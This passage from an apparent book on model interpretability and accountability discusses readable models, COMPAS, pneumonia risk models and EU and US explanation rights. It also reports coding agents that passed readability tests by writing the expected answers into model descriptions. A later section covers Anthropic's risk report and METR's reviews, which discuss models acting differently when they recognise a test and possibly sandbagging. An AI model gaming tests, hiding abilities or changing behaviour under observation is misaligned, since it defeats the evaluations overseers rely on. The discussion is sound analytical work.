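Some of these difficulties arise because human readers tire and cannot keep 78 plots in mind. An AI system could question the models instead. *AGENTIC-IMODELS* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents models designed for this purpose, which are meant to predict well and to make sense to a language model that reads a printed description of them.

They wrote 200 short tests. In a typical test, the language model receives a linear model's printed formula, such as y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01, and has to work out the linear model's prediction when x₀ is 2 and the other features are 0. In other tests, it has to identify the most important feature or find the value of a feature that would produce a given output. An applicant or regulator might ask similar questions, and a computer can check each answer.

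Coding agents then wrote new kinds of model, tested them for accuracy and readability, and revised them, usually over 50 to 200 rounds. Existing models showed a clear trade-off between accuracy and readability. TabPFN, the tabular foundation model, was the most accurate but passed only 17% of the readability tests, while ordinary linear regression passed 69% but was much less accurate. One of the new models, HingeEBM, passed 71% and was nearly as accurate as TabPFN. All the datasets were small, with at most 1,000 rows and 50 features.

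The new models also helped agents with complete analyses. Four agents answered 13 research questions for which human experts had supplied reference answers. Access to the models raised the agents' grades by 8% to 73%, and the strongest agent improved least. In a study of mortgage lending, HingeEBM's printed weights showed a small effect of the applicant's gender, and one agent's average grade rose from 4.6 to 8.6 out of 10. Another language model did the grading, which may have introduced errors.

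In the same experiment, some of the agents' models passed the automated tests because the agents had written the expected answers directly into the printed descriptions. Singh and colleagues discovered this because they had held back 157 of the 200 tests, and these models did much worse on those. A company that published a fixed list of questions for its models to answer could run into the same problem.

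HingeEBM describes each feature's effect with a simple slope but uses a more detailed calculation to make its predictions. The description is therefore an approximation, as LIME's is, and an agent that reads only the description can give a wrong answer about a particular borrower. Letting the agent also run the model would help. If the agent then reported that an extra £2,000 of income would have led to approval, the bank could check that claim with a single run, even if no one understood how the agent had found it.

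## Cases from deployed systems

Researchers who plant a false cue in a model's training data know what an explanation should reveal. People in hospitals and courts don't know this in advance, and a mistake there can kill a patient or keep someone in prison. The important questions about each system below are whether the task needed a complex model, what people could not see, whether complexity or secrecy hid it, and who was accountable for the result.

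### Pneumonia patients with asthma

In the mid-1990s, researchers from several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues) reports that neural networks made the best predictions. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, so the network ranked about 90 more pairs of patients correctly in every thousand. On a second dataset, the network's AUC was only about 0.02 higher.

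The researchers chose logistic regression anyway. Another method, which learned if-then rules, had found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. But a model that had learned this pattern and helped decide who needed a bed would have marked them as safe to send home, without the care that had kept them alive.

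The researchers were sure that the network had learned this pattern too. They could have repaired it, for example by removing asthma from the features, but they didn't because they worried that it had learned other patterns they didn't know about. Perhaps pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, and the network had learned that pregnancy lowered the risk. The logistic regression model had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could find its weight on asthma and change the sign.

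Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to the second dataset, which covered 14,199 patients with 46 features each. They fitted an additive model with one term per feature and ten terms for pairs. They also tried the same kinds of model on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. The AUCs were:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
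|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive, with pairs of features | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (another ensemble) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

On these figures, neither task required an uninterpretable model. But the pneumonia column comes from the dataset on which the network had only a small lead in the 1990s, so it doesn't show whether an additive model could have closed the 0.09 gap on the other dataset.

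The additive model again gave asthma a negative score, and it also gave negative scores to chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Nobody had noticed those last two patterns in the 1990s. The abstract of a later AAAS talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that the old network had probably learned about chest pain and heart disease too. The researchers had missed this because the rule-learning method produced no rules about them. Their fear of hidden patterns was therefore reasonable, although the network never reached a clinical trial and no one knows what harm it would have done.

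The plots also revealed a problem with the records. Heart rate was recorded as 0 for 91% of patients, which meant that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. If a hospital later began recording every patient's pulse, the model would have to make predictions from values, such as 75, that were absent from its training data.

The network may not have had to remain a mystery. The researchers could have taken every patient's record, switched asthma from "no" to "yes", and averaged the change in predicted risk. Forty-six such tests would have covered the single features, and another 1,035 the pairs. These tests would probably have revealed the pattern for chest pain, but they would not have ruled out a dangerous pattern involving three or more features. The additive model can't contain such a pattern, so a doctor can see everything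 it does by going through its 56 plots.

A reader who can see the asthma term still can't tell from it alone whether it is a mistake. Caruana (2022) points out in the talk slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the unrepaired model is a good one for a health insurer. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients who receive the usual care, and asthma patients who receive it do die less often. A doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know what would happen without that care. The model's formula and accuracy are the same in both cases, so only someone who knows how hospitals treated the patients in the records can see the difference.

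The researchers who wanted to try the network on patients would have had to answer for it. They asked themselves how they could defend it before anyone was at risk, and they chose a model that they could defend.

### One patient among 4,456 terms

The model for returning patients is a harder test of readability. Caruana and colleagues trained it on 195,901 patients with 3,956 features each, and it has 4,456 terms. No doctor will read all of them, so the researchers sorted the terms for each patient by how much each one raised that patient's risk.

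One patient had a 93% predicted chance of returning to hospital, compared with an average of about 9%. The four largest terms counted previous hospital stays: 40 in all, 19 in the last year, ten in the last six months and four in the last three. The next two were for large amounts of an antibiotic and of a drug for high blood pressure and angina. A doctor could infer that the patient probably had heart disease and an infection not responding to treatment. Caruana and colleagues stress that this inference is the doctor's own, because the model records only correlations.

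The model's terms add up on a scale called log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. The average risk of 8.91% is −2.32 on this scale and the patient's 93.26% is 2.63, so the terms added about 4.95 points in total. The six largest contributed 1.49 points, or about 30%. All the terms can be inspected, and the researchers found that usually fewer than 100 matter for any one patient, but a short list of reasons can still leave out most of a score.

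### Manhole fires in New York

In the manhole project described earlier, Rudin and her team gave up no accuracy by using a readable model. The readable model also led to better data, thanks to the engineers' comments.

Drawing on experience of this kind, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that in real projects a readable model helps people find errors in the data, so interpretability often leads to better accuracy. They also argue that there is no scientific evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability when the whole process of collecting and correcting data is considered. The manhole project supports the first claim better than the second. Nobody tested whether the same engineers would have found the same errors using explanations of a complex model, and the corrected records would presumably have improved a complex model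 as well.

### COMPAS and Eric Loomis

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His case became the best-known legal test of a risk score in the United States. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) details what he could and could not find out about the score.

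The report prepared for Loomis's sentencing included an assessment by COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe that predicts reoffending. COMPAS rated him a high risk on all three of its scales, which cover conduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. The judge refused probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". The two sentences included a total of six years of confinement.

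Loomis could see his scores, each on a scale of one to ten. He could also see the answers to 21 questions about his record that had gone into the assessment, such as 12 previous arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. He could have corrected a wrong answer. But Northpointe treated the formula as a trade secret, so he could not see how much each answer counted. An expert witness for the defense said the judge did not know whether the program had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

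The secrecy left the two sides disputing how COMPAS used a defendant's sex. Loomis contended that it counted being male as a reason for higher risk. The state replied that the program assessed men and women in the same way and then compared each person with others of the same sex. Inspecting the formula would have shown which was right, but the two sides argued the case up to the state's highest court without settling the question.

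Errors in the answers are a separate danger. Rudin and colleagues report that COMPAS can require more than 130 variables, and that mistyped entries in such systems may have led to years of extra imprisonment for some people. If the court provides the full list of entries, a defendant can check it for typing errors without knowing the formula. But showing that an error changed the score requires running the program again with the correct entry or working through the formula.

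There is little sign that the task needed so many variables. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson cited a 2014 study by Zhang and colleagues in which a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of previous arrests did as well as COMPAS. Rudin and colleagues likewise find COMPAS no more accurate than a very small decision tree that uses a couple of variables. Some of them build such trees themselves, but the 2014 study supports the same conclusion.

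Outsiders don't know whether COMPAS's formula is complex, so the case is weak evidence that accuracy requires complexity or that complexity prevents accountability. The formula might fit on one page, in which case publishing it would have answered most of Loomis's questions.

### What outsiders could learn about COMPAS

Researchers can test a score without knowing how it is calculated if they have the scores and know what people did afterwards. Several had done so by the time the court ruled, with mixed results. A New York study found the scale for general reoffending satisfactory, with an accuracy of 71%. In California, a 2007 review found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A 2010 study there found that the general scale met the conventional standard of 0.70, but the scale for violence did not. Wisconsin had not completed a study of its own population,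 although its corrections department had adopted the program statewide in 2012.

The news organisation ProPublica tested the scores in another way, using records from Broward County in Florida. It reported that COMPAS was far more likely to overstate the risk of black defendants than of white ones, and more likely to understate the risk of white defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis, but both sides could argue from the scores and the defendants' later arrests without using the formula.

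ProPublica built an approximation of COMPAS, found that race was important in it, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race in ways that age and criminal history did not explain. Rudin and colleagues call this a mistake, because a feature can be important in an approximation even if the original model does not use it.

For example, suppose a secret score depends only on age and gives 8 points at age 20, 2 points at 30 and 2 points at 40. An outsider who fits a straight line to equal numbers of people at each age will get 7, 4 and 1. The line is 2 points too high for the 30-year-olds and 1 point too low for everyone else. If one racial group includes more 30-year-olds than another, adding race to the approximation will reduce its errors, and race will receive a weight even though the secret score never used it.

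Rudin and colleagues say that COMPAS's dependence on race remains unclear, and they don't conclude that it is free of racial bias. The true formula would show whether race is an input, but not whether the score treats racial groups fairly, since age and arrests may be related to race.

### What the court decided

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence in July 2016. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score also may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, and judges must give independent reasons for a sentence.

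The court also required a written warning in every sentencing report that contains a COMPAS score. The warning must state that the formula is secret and that the program identifies groups of high-risk offenders, not high-risk individuals. It must also state that the scores may be biased against minority offenders, that no validation study had been completed for Wisconsin's population, and that Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

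According to Wisconsin's corrections department, someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has failed under supervision will get a medium or high risk score for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence. The department expects its staff to disagree with the computed risk in about one case in ten. Even if the formula were fully published, a judge would still have to decide whether the defendant was one of those exceptions.

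Loomis lost largely because the sentencing judge could give reasons of his own. The judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS, which had only reinforced his view. He was accountable in the usual way, because a higher court could examine his reasons. But he had named the risk assessment among his grounds at the time, and nobody can repeat the sentencing without the score to check whether the sentence would have been the same.

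Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to insist that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. The distinction is clear in law, but it is difficult for judges to apply to their own reasoning. In the dog-breed experiment described earlier, a warning about false cues did not change the median rating from people who saw only a faulty network's predictions. Judges may do better, because they know far more about a defendant than those participants knew about the network. But a warning that a formula is secret does not help them tell when a particular score is wrong.

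Northpointe, the company that designed COMPAS and the only organisation that could have explained it, was absent from the case. It had asked to submit a brief on the program's history and accuracy, but the court refused without giving a reason. Abrahamson recalled that the judges repeatedly asked both lawyers how the program worked and received few answers. She called refusing the brief a mistake because the court "needed all the help it could get". The court, which was the forum in Bovens's terms, questioned the judge who had used the score but never questioned the company.

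The company, equivant, welcomed the result. Its account, *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, carried a headline saying that the court had affirmed the use of COMPAS in sentencing, though it also quoted the condition that judges must observe the limits. The court had been more reserved about accuracy, writing that it was in no position to judge the scientific reliability of the studies on either side.

### Choosing embryos

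Testing a model from outside is reliable only if the test cases are well chosen. Rudin and colleagues describe fertility clinics that use black-box models to help choose embryos, although nobody has tested those models in randomised controlled trials. They cite Afnan and colleagues (2021), who found that one reported AUC was too high because the sample included many obvious cases.

The effect can be large. Suppose a model has to tell embryos that could lead to a pregnancy from those that could not, and on difficult pairs it ranks the better embryo first 60% of the time. Suppose also that half of the unsuitable embryos in the test are so plainly damaged that any embryologist would reject them, and the model always ranks them last. Its AUC is then 0.8, the average of 0.6 and 1. That figure is correct for the sample, but the clinic needs help only with the difficult pairs, where the model's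 60% is little better than the 50% expected from chance.

A clinic could discover this by removing the obvious cases and testing the model again, without understanding how it works. Noticing that a model trained elsewhere had begun to fail on the clinic's own patients would be harder. Afnan and colleagues warn that clinics may have to copy the conditions under which the developer trained the model, because they cannot detect its errors as they happen. They also ask who is accountable when such a model causes harm. Patients can't easily pursue that question, because the clinic can't follow the model's reasoning well enough to discuss it with them.

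### A developer's case for its own models

Disclosure to the user would not be enough for general-purpose language models, because the developer doesn't fully understand the model either. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic tries to account for such models without a complete explanation of how they work. One part of the report covers misalignment, meaning that a model has aims or tendencies its developer did not intend.

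Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, and that the misalignment it knows about is unlikely to do much harm. It considers it very unlikely that a model has severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that nobody has noticed. It bases this judgment on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Anthropic also argues that if a model did misbehave in particular situations, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

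Tests of behaviour are less reliable when a model can tell that it is being tested. The pneumonia network could not tell a test record from a real patient, but Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic's models sometimes recognised that they were in a test and behaved differently. Anthropic accepts that this may happen more often than its researchers can detect. A model might also "sandbag", or do worse on purpose, so a low score on a test of dangerous abilities could mean that the model lacks the ability or that it is hiding it.

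METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to the safeguards and to training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

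An argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited doesn't require anyone to interpret the network. If a model can't carry out a harmful plan, its intentions matter less. But the argument weakens as models become more capable, and evaluators can disagree about where the limits are. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered whether the models could speed up AI research. It again judged the risk of catastrophe low for the models of mid-July, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

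Secrecy played a part as well as complexity. Jurkovic and colleagues saw Anthropic's internal version of the report but worked from that document alone, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, though it removed none. For the November review, METR also received extensive non-public data. The reviewers could question Anthropic and publish an unfavourable verdict, which is much of what Bovens asks of a forum. But they depended on the company for access and could not impose a penalty.

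### Which cases become known

Nobody can estimate from a few famous disputes how often complex models cause harm, or how often organisations fail to explain them. Journalists and judges hear about systems after something appears to have gone wrong. When a bank's complex model works well, the bank has little reason to publish an account of it, and customers have little reason to sue. Some failures also never reach journalists or judges, because a person harmed by a hidden pattern may have no reason to suspect the model.

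Who tells the stories also affects which ones become famous. Caruana and Rudin both develop readable models, and they use their own pneumonia and manhole projects to show why such models are worth having. A developer of neural networks would probably choose other examples, such as a scan in which a network found a tumour that a short formula would have missed.

The causes also differ. Publishing the COMPAS formula might have made the model mostly understandable without simplifying it. The asthma pattern came from how hospitals had treated patients, and any method trained on those records was liable to learn it. Even a readable model would have sent the same patients home if nobody had inspected it.

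## What the law asks of those who use complex models

A company has little reason to let outsiders question its model, but the law can force it to answer. European and American law both entitle people turned down by a lender to some explanation of the decision. The two systems require different kinds of explanation, and some kinds are much easier to give than others when the model is complex.

### When an agency calculates the score and a lender refuses the loan

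The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can give her own view, contest the result and demand that a human step in. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

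Credit scoring seemed to offer a way around these rules because one company calculates the score and another decides whether to lend. The scoring agency can say that it made no decision, and the lender that it doesn't know how the score was calculated. The German agency SCHUFA relied on this division when an applicant, called OQ in the court papers, asked how it had scored them.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled on credit scoring in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA judgment. According to a summary by the law firm Michalsons, an agency that calculates a score is itself making an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the court also treated Article 22 of the GDPR as a ban with exceptions, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. The court left a court in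 Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption allowed this kind of scoring.

The judgment plainly covers a bank whose staff approve whatever the score suggests. At a bank whose loan officers often overrule the score, Article 22 doesn't apply if the officer's own assessment really decides the outcome. The GDPR guarantees information about the logic behind a decision only when Article 22 covers that decision.

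Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* points out that the SCHUFA judgment left open how much an agency has to reveal. The court answered that question 14 months later, in a dispute over a phone contract.

### A phone contract in Vienna

An Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in court papers as CK. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically rated her as not creditworthy. When the data protection authority ordered the agency to explain its logic, the agency claimed trade secrecy. It had told CK only that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

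A federal court held in 2019 that this was not enough. The agency added nothing, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, declared that the agency had complied. CK then took the city to court.

By that stage the agency's account looked wrong as well as short on detail. The information it had sent CK, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good, yet the profile used to refuse her the contract rated her unable to afford €10 a month. The account was easy to read, but it seemed to describe a different calculation from the one that led to the refusal.

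The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought the agency should give CK the data it had used, its mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check whether the agency had applied it.

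The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism behind an automated decision works and of the result it produced. Scholars had disagreed for years about whether this right existed. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi denied it in 2017, partly because the word "explanation" appears only in a recital, a part of the preamble that isn't binding by itself. The court instead found the right in Article 15, reasoning that people can't contest a decision effectively without understanding the reasons for it.

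The explanation must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied", briefly and clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data the organisation used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise or intelligible enough to meet this standard. The CJEU added that the duty to explain applies even when the calculation is complex.

These requirements are hard to meet together for a large neural network. Nobody could understand a printout of its weights, although that would describe exactly what it applied. LIME can give a short list of reasons that is easy to understand, but the list may not match what the network did. For credit profiles, the CJEU suggested telling the person how far different data about her would have led to a different result. A bank can find that out by running the model again with altered data, however complex the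 model is. But the court said only that the judges in Vienna "could" find such an answer sufficient, so giving one does not guarantee compliance.

The agency also could not withhold information simply by claiming it was a trade secret. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU ruled that Austria could not keep a law that normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted.

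CK may therefore never see the formula, but someone independent of the company can. That is more than Eric Loomis got in Wisconsin. An authority that receives a complex model still has to test whether the company's explanation describes it accurately, which would not be easy from a list of weights. The authority would do better to ask for a working copy of the model and run CK's data through it.

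### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act creates a separate right that covers some decisions the GDPR misses. The European Commission's *Article 86* gives this right to anyone affected by a decision that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. If a loan officer weighs a score and then makes up her own mind, her decision is outside Article 22 of the GDPR but may well fall under Article 86.

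Article 86 applies to the systems in Annex III, except those that help run critical infrastructure such as water and electricity supplies. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, education, law enforcement and, as Cobalt's *Digital omnibus on AI* mentions, creditworthiness assessment.

The person makes her request to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, not to the company that built it. She is entitled to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. A bank that bought its model from a vendor can easily explain what part the score played, but it may need the vendor's help to explain why the score was low.

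Article 86 does not apply where another EU law already provides the same right. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the main European consumer organisation, accepts that the article will not apply where the GDPR right to an explanation does. It also argues that the reasoning in CK's case applies to Article 86, because both rights concern "meaningful" explanations and exist so that people can use their other rights.

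BEUC also wants the explanation to reveal possible breaches of the Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight, so that consumers could complain to a regulator. That would be useful, but the Act's wording does not clearly require it. A bank could truthfully describe the role of a score and the main elements of a refusal without mentioning how the model was tested. BEUC wants official guidelines to settle the point and warns that without them the right to an explanation could become a formality.

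It is hard to say whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. The amending text, on EUR-Lex, postpones the first three sections of Chapter III, which define high-risk systems and set out the duties of those who build and use them. These sections will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86. Formally, then, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, when the Act became generally applicable according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. *Article 86*, on the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the same date.

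Two other provisions may leave Article 86 with almost nothing to apply to. The rule that classifies systems as high-risk is among those moved to December 2027, so a bank could argue that no scoring model is legally high-risk until then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, whose list is already public.

The Omnibus rewrote Article 111 of the Act, which now covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the high-risk rules take effect only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Taken literally, this exempts every scoring model that private banks use today. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) The preamble on EUR-Lex adds that the relevant date is the first sale of a type and model, so a vendor who has sold one copy before the deadline can keep selling identical copies after it. A bank that retrains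 its model every year will want to know whether new weights count as a significant design change.

The courts will have to work out how these provisions fit together, unless official guidance explains it first. Until then, an applicant in Europe has a much stronger case under the GDPR, if a computer effectively made the decision.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before most banks used machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It may not simply say that she failed to reach the qualifying score. The duty applies whether a computer or a person made the decision, so the question the court faced in the SCHUFA case does not arise.

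Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender that uses a scoring system must name factors that the system actually scored, and it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason for the decision. It need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable, and the factor need not make sense to the applicant. The commentary suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

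In a May 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency for consumer finance, applied these rules to complex models. It said that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand one's own model is no defence. It also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that a lender must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

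A circular is guidance, so a bureau under new leadership can withdraw it without asking Congress. The duty to give specific reasons would remain, because it comes from the Act and the regulation. Withdrawal would remove a clear official statement that a model's complexity does not excuse a lender from that duty.

Outside consumer credit, Americans have had to rely on more general rights. In 2017 a federal judge in Houston allowed teachers to pursue a constitutional claim against their school district, which used secret scores in deciding whom to dismiss. The judge let the claim proceed because the teachers had no meaningful way to check that the scores were correct. Their complaint was similar to CK's, but no statute entitled them to an explanation.

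### One refused loan and three answers

An imaginary refusal shows how these rules differ in practice. Suppose a bank uses an additive model with four features. Everyone starts with 420 points, and the bank lends to anyone with at least 600. Applicants get 4 points per thousand of income, plus 60 points for no missed payments, 35 for one or 10 for two. The third column below gives the refused applicant's points, which come to 584 with the starting 420. The last two columns give the average points of all applicants and of those who only just passed.

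| Feature | Applicant | Her points | All applicants | Just passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | 31,000 | 124 | 140 | 118 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| Share of credit limit used | 80% | 20 | 40 | 35 |
| Time at address | 1 year | 10 | 20 | 12 |

Suppose also that one of the missed payments belongs to someone else with the same name, and that neither she nor the bank knows this.

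The bank could send her an attribution list. Compared with all applicants, she lost 40 points on missed payments, 20 on credit use, 16 on income and 10 on time at her address. Compared with those who just passed, she lost 15 on credit use, 10 on missed payments and 2 on time at her address, and her income was slightly higher than theirs. The commentary on Regulation B accepts both comparisons, so two American lenders with identical models could lawfully give her different main reasons.

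Either list would probably satisfy American law. Whether it would satisfy the GDPR is less certain, because a list of factors shows which data mattered but not what would have changed the result. Under Article 86 the list could serve as the "main elements", but the bank would also have to describe the score's role, for example by saying that an officer could have overruled it but chose not to. The list gives her a reason to check her payment record, where she may find the mistake, but it doesn't show that the mistake caused the refusal.

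The bank could instead tell her that it would have approved her if her income were 4,000 higher. This is true, because another 4,000 would add 16 points and bring her score to exactly 600. The court in CK's case pointed to answers of this kind, so a European judge might well accept it, although it leaves out the other three facts that the bank used. An American lender would be taking a risk if it sent only this answer, because income was not her biggest problem on either comparison and the answer omits her missed payments and credit use.

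She could contest the refusal if the bank had understated her income, for instance by ignoring a regular bonus. But the answer would not lead her to the falsely recorded missed payment, and she might spend two years trying to earn more.

The table and the rules for awarding points are the full calculation. Simple addition shows that one fewer missed payment would add 25 points, raising her score to 609. If the record is wrong, she can ask the bank to correct it and show that the correction reverses the decision. She can also challenge a rule, such as the one on time at an address, which may count against recent immigrants. The table shows how much that rule affects the score.

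The European court objected to complex formulas because they are not intelligible, so a labelled table with four rows should pass. An additive model with 78 plots might not pass unless the bank picked out the terms that mattered. An American lender using the table would still have to say which rows were the principal reasons for its decision.

If the bank used a large tree ensemble instead, it could not offer the table, and it would have to check the attribution list it got from a program such as SHAP. But it could still run the model four times, once each with a higher income, one fewer missed payment, lower credit use and a longer stay at the same address. These runs would show that the missed payment was decisive. They would give her most of what she could learn from the table about her own case.

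They would not tell her much beyond it. With a complex model, an extra 4,000 might lead to approval even though an extra 8,000 would not. The answer may also be out of date by the time she earns the money, because the bank may have retrained the model.

### Positions on what accountability requires

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell made the best-known case for answers of the "if your income were higher" kind, which they call counterfactual explanations, in a paper that appeared in 2017. They wanted people to be able to understand a decision, contest it and learn how to get a better one, all without anyone having to open the model. Their method searches for an altered application x′ that is close to the real one, x, and that receives the desired score y′. In simplified form it looks for the x′ that minimises

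λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Here f is the model, and the program raises the number λ until the altered application's score is close enough to the desired one. The sum adds up the changes to the features, each divided by MADₖ, the median distance of people's values from the middle value for that feature. This division makes a change in an amount of money comparable with a change in the number of missed payments.

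If this typical distance is 8,000 for income and 1 for missed payments, the extra income in the loan example counts as a change of 4,000 / 8,000 = 0.5, and removing one missed payment counts as a change of 1. The program reports the income because that change is smaller, and this is the answer that left the applicant unaware of the bank's mistake.

Whoever chooses the distance measure and the number of counterfactuals to send controls what the applicant finds out. A lender with something to hide could choose a counterfactual that doesn't reveal it. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different ones, which would help, and a regulator could require one for every feature. The researchers also concede that counterfactuals don't supply the statistics needed to show that a model discriminates. A regulator can get those statistics by comparing results across many applicants, which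 a single applicant can't do.

Rudin thinks it is a mistake to build a black box and explain it afterwards. In 2019 she proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. She also suggested a milder rule that would require organisations introducing black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. With an interpretable model, the bank in the example could send every applicant the actual calculation instead of an approximation.

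Her main rule has no effect when the complex model is more accurate, which is when the choice is hard. The new foundation models beat additive ones on average, and a simpler model's extra errors harm borrowers and patients. Defenders of the rule can answer that an average doesn't show which model is more accurate for a particular bank, and that the milder rule would at least produce that evidence. This seems right, but a company that wants to sell a complex model has an incentive to put little effort into the simple one it must report, so someone independent would need to repeat the comparison.

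The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should not insist on explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't fully know why lithium steadies people's moods. They rely on evidence that the drugs work. Theories about why a treatment should work have often turned out to be wrong, so London thinks a plausible explanation can be a worse guide than careful testing. By this argument, a hospital should ask whether a model is accurate and reliable for its intended use.

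The pneumonia network is a difficult case for London because it was the most accurate model, yet using it would probably have sent asthma patients home. Its accuracy was measured on past records, whereas a drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug. London can reply that the network needed better testing, because his standard requires evidence from a model's actual use and the network had none. This answers the objection in principle, but a trial might have revealed the asthma problem only after patients died.

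His argument is also weaker for banks. A patient and a doctor want the same outcome, and a patient who recovers has little need to contest the prescription, but a bank's interests conflict with those of a borrower it rejects. The bank also never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid, so it can't directly measure its accuracy on them.

Cobbe, Lee and Singh proposed in 2021 that the whole process around a model should be reviewable. Their idea comes from administrative law, in which judges examine how officials reached a decision. An organisation would record why it commissioned the system, how it chose the data and built the model, how staff used each output, and what happened when somebody investigated a problem. American bank regulators had taken a similar approach in their 2011 guidance, which called for checks on a model's design, continued monitoring, comparison of its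 outputs with actual outcomes, and challenge from people with enough knowledge and authority to be heard.

Such records can reveal problems that no explanation of a model's output would. They could show what Northpointe had designed COMPAS for, or how hospitals had treated the patients in the pneumonia data. They also make it easier to identify the people who should answer for a decision.

But a bank could keep perfect records and still be unable to tell the applicant why her score was 584. The one fact she needs might be hard to find among thousands of pages, and the organisation under review decides what goes into them. Cobbe and colleagues accept that disclosure has to suit its audience, so an auditor and an applicant should receive different things. A useful record for the applicant would be a short list of each fact the bank used about her and its source, and it would show the second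 missed payment under somebody else's account number.
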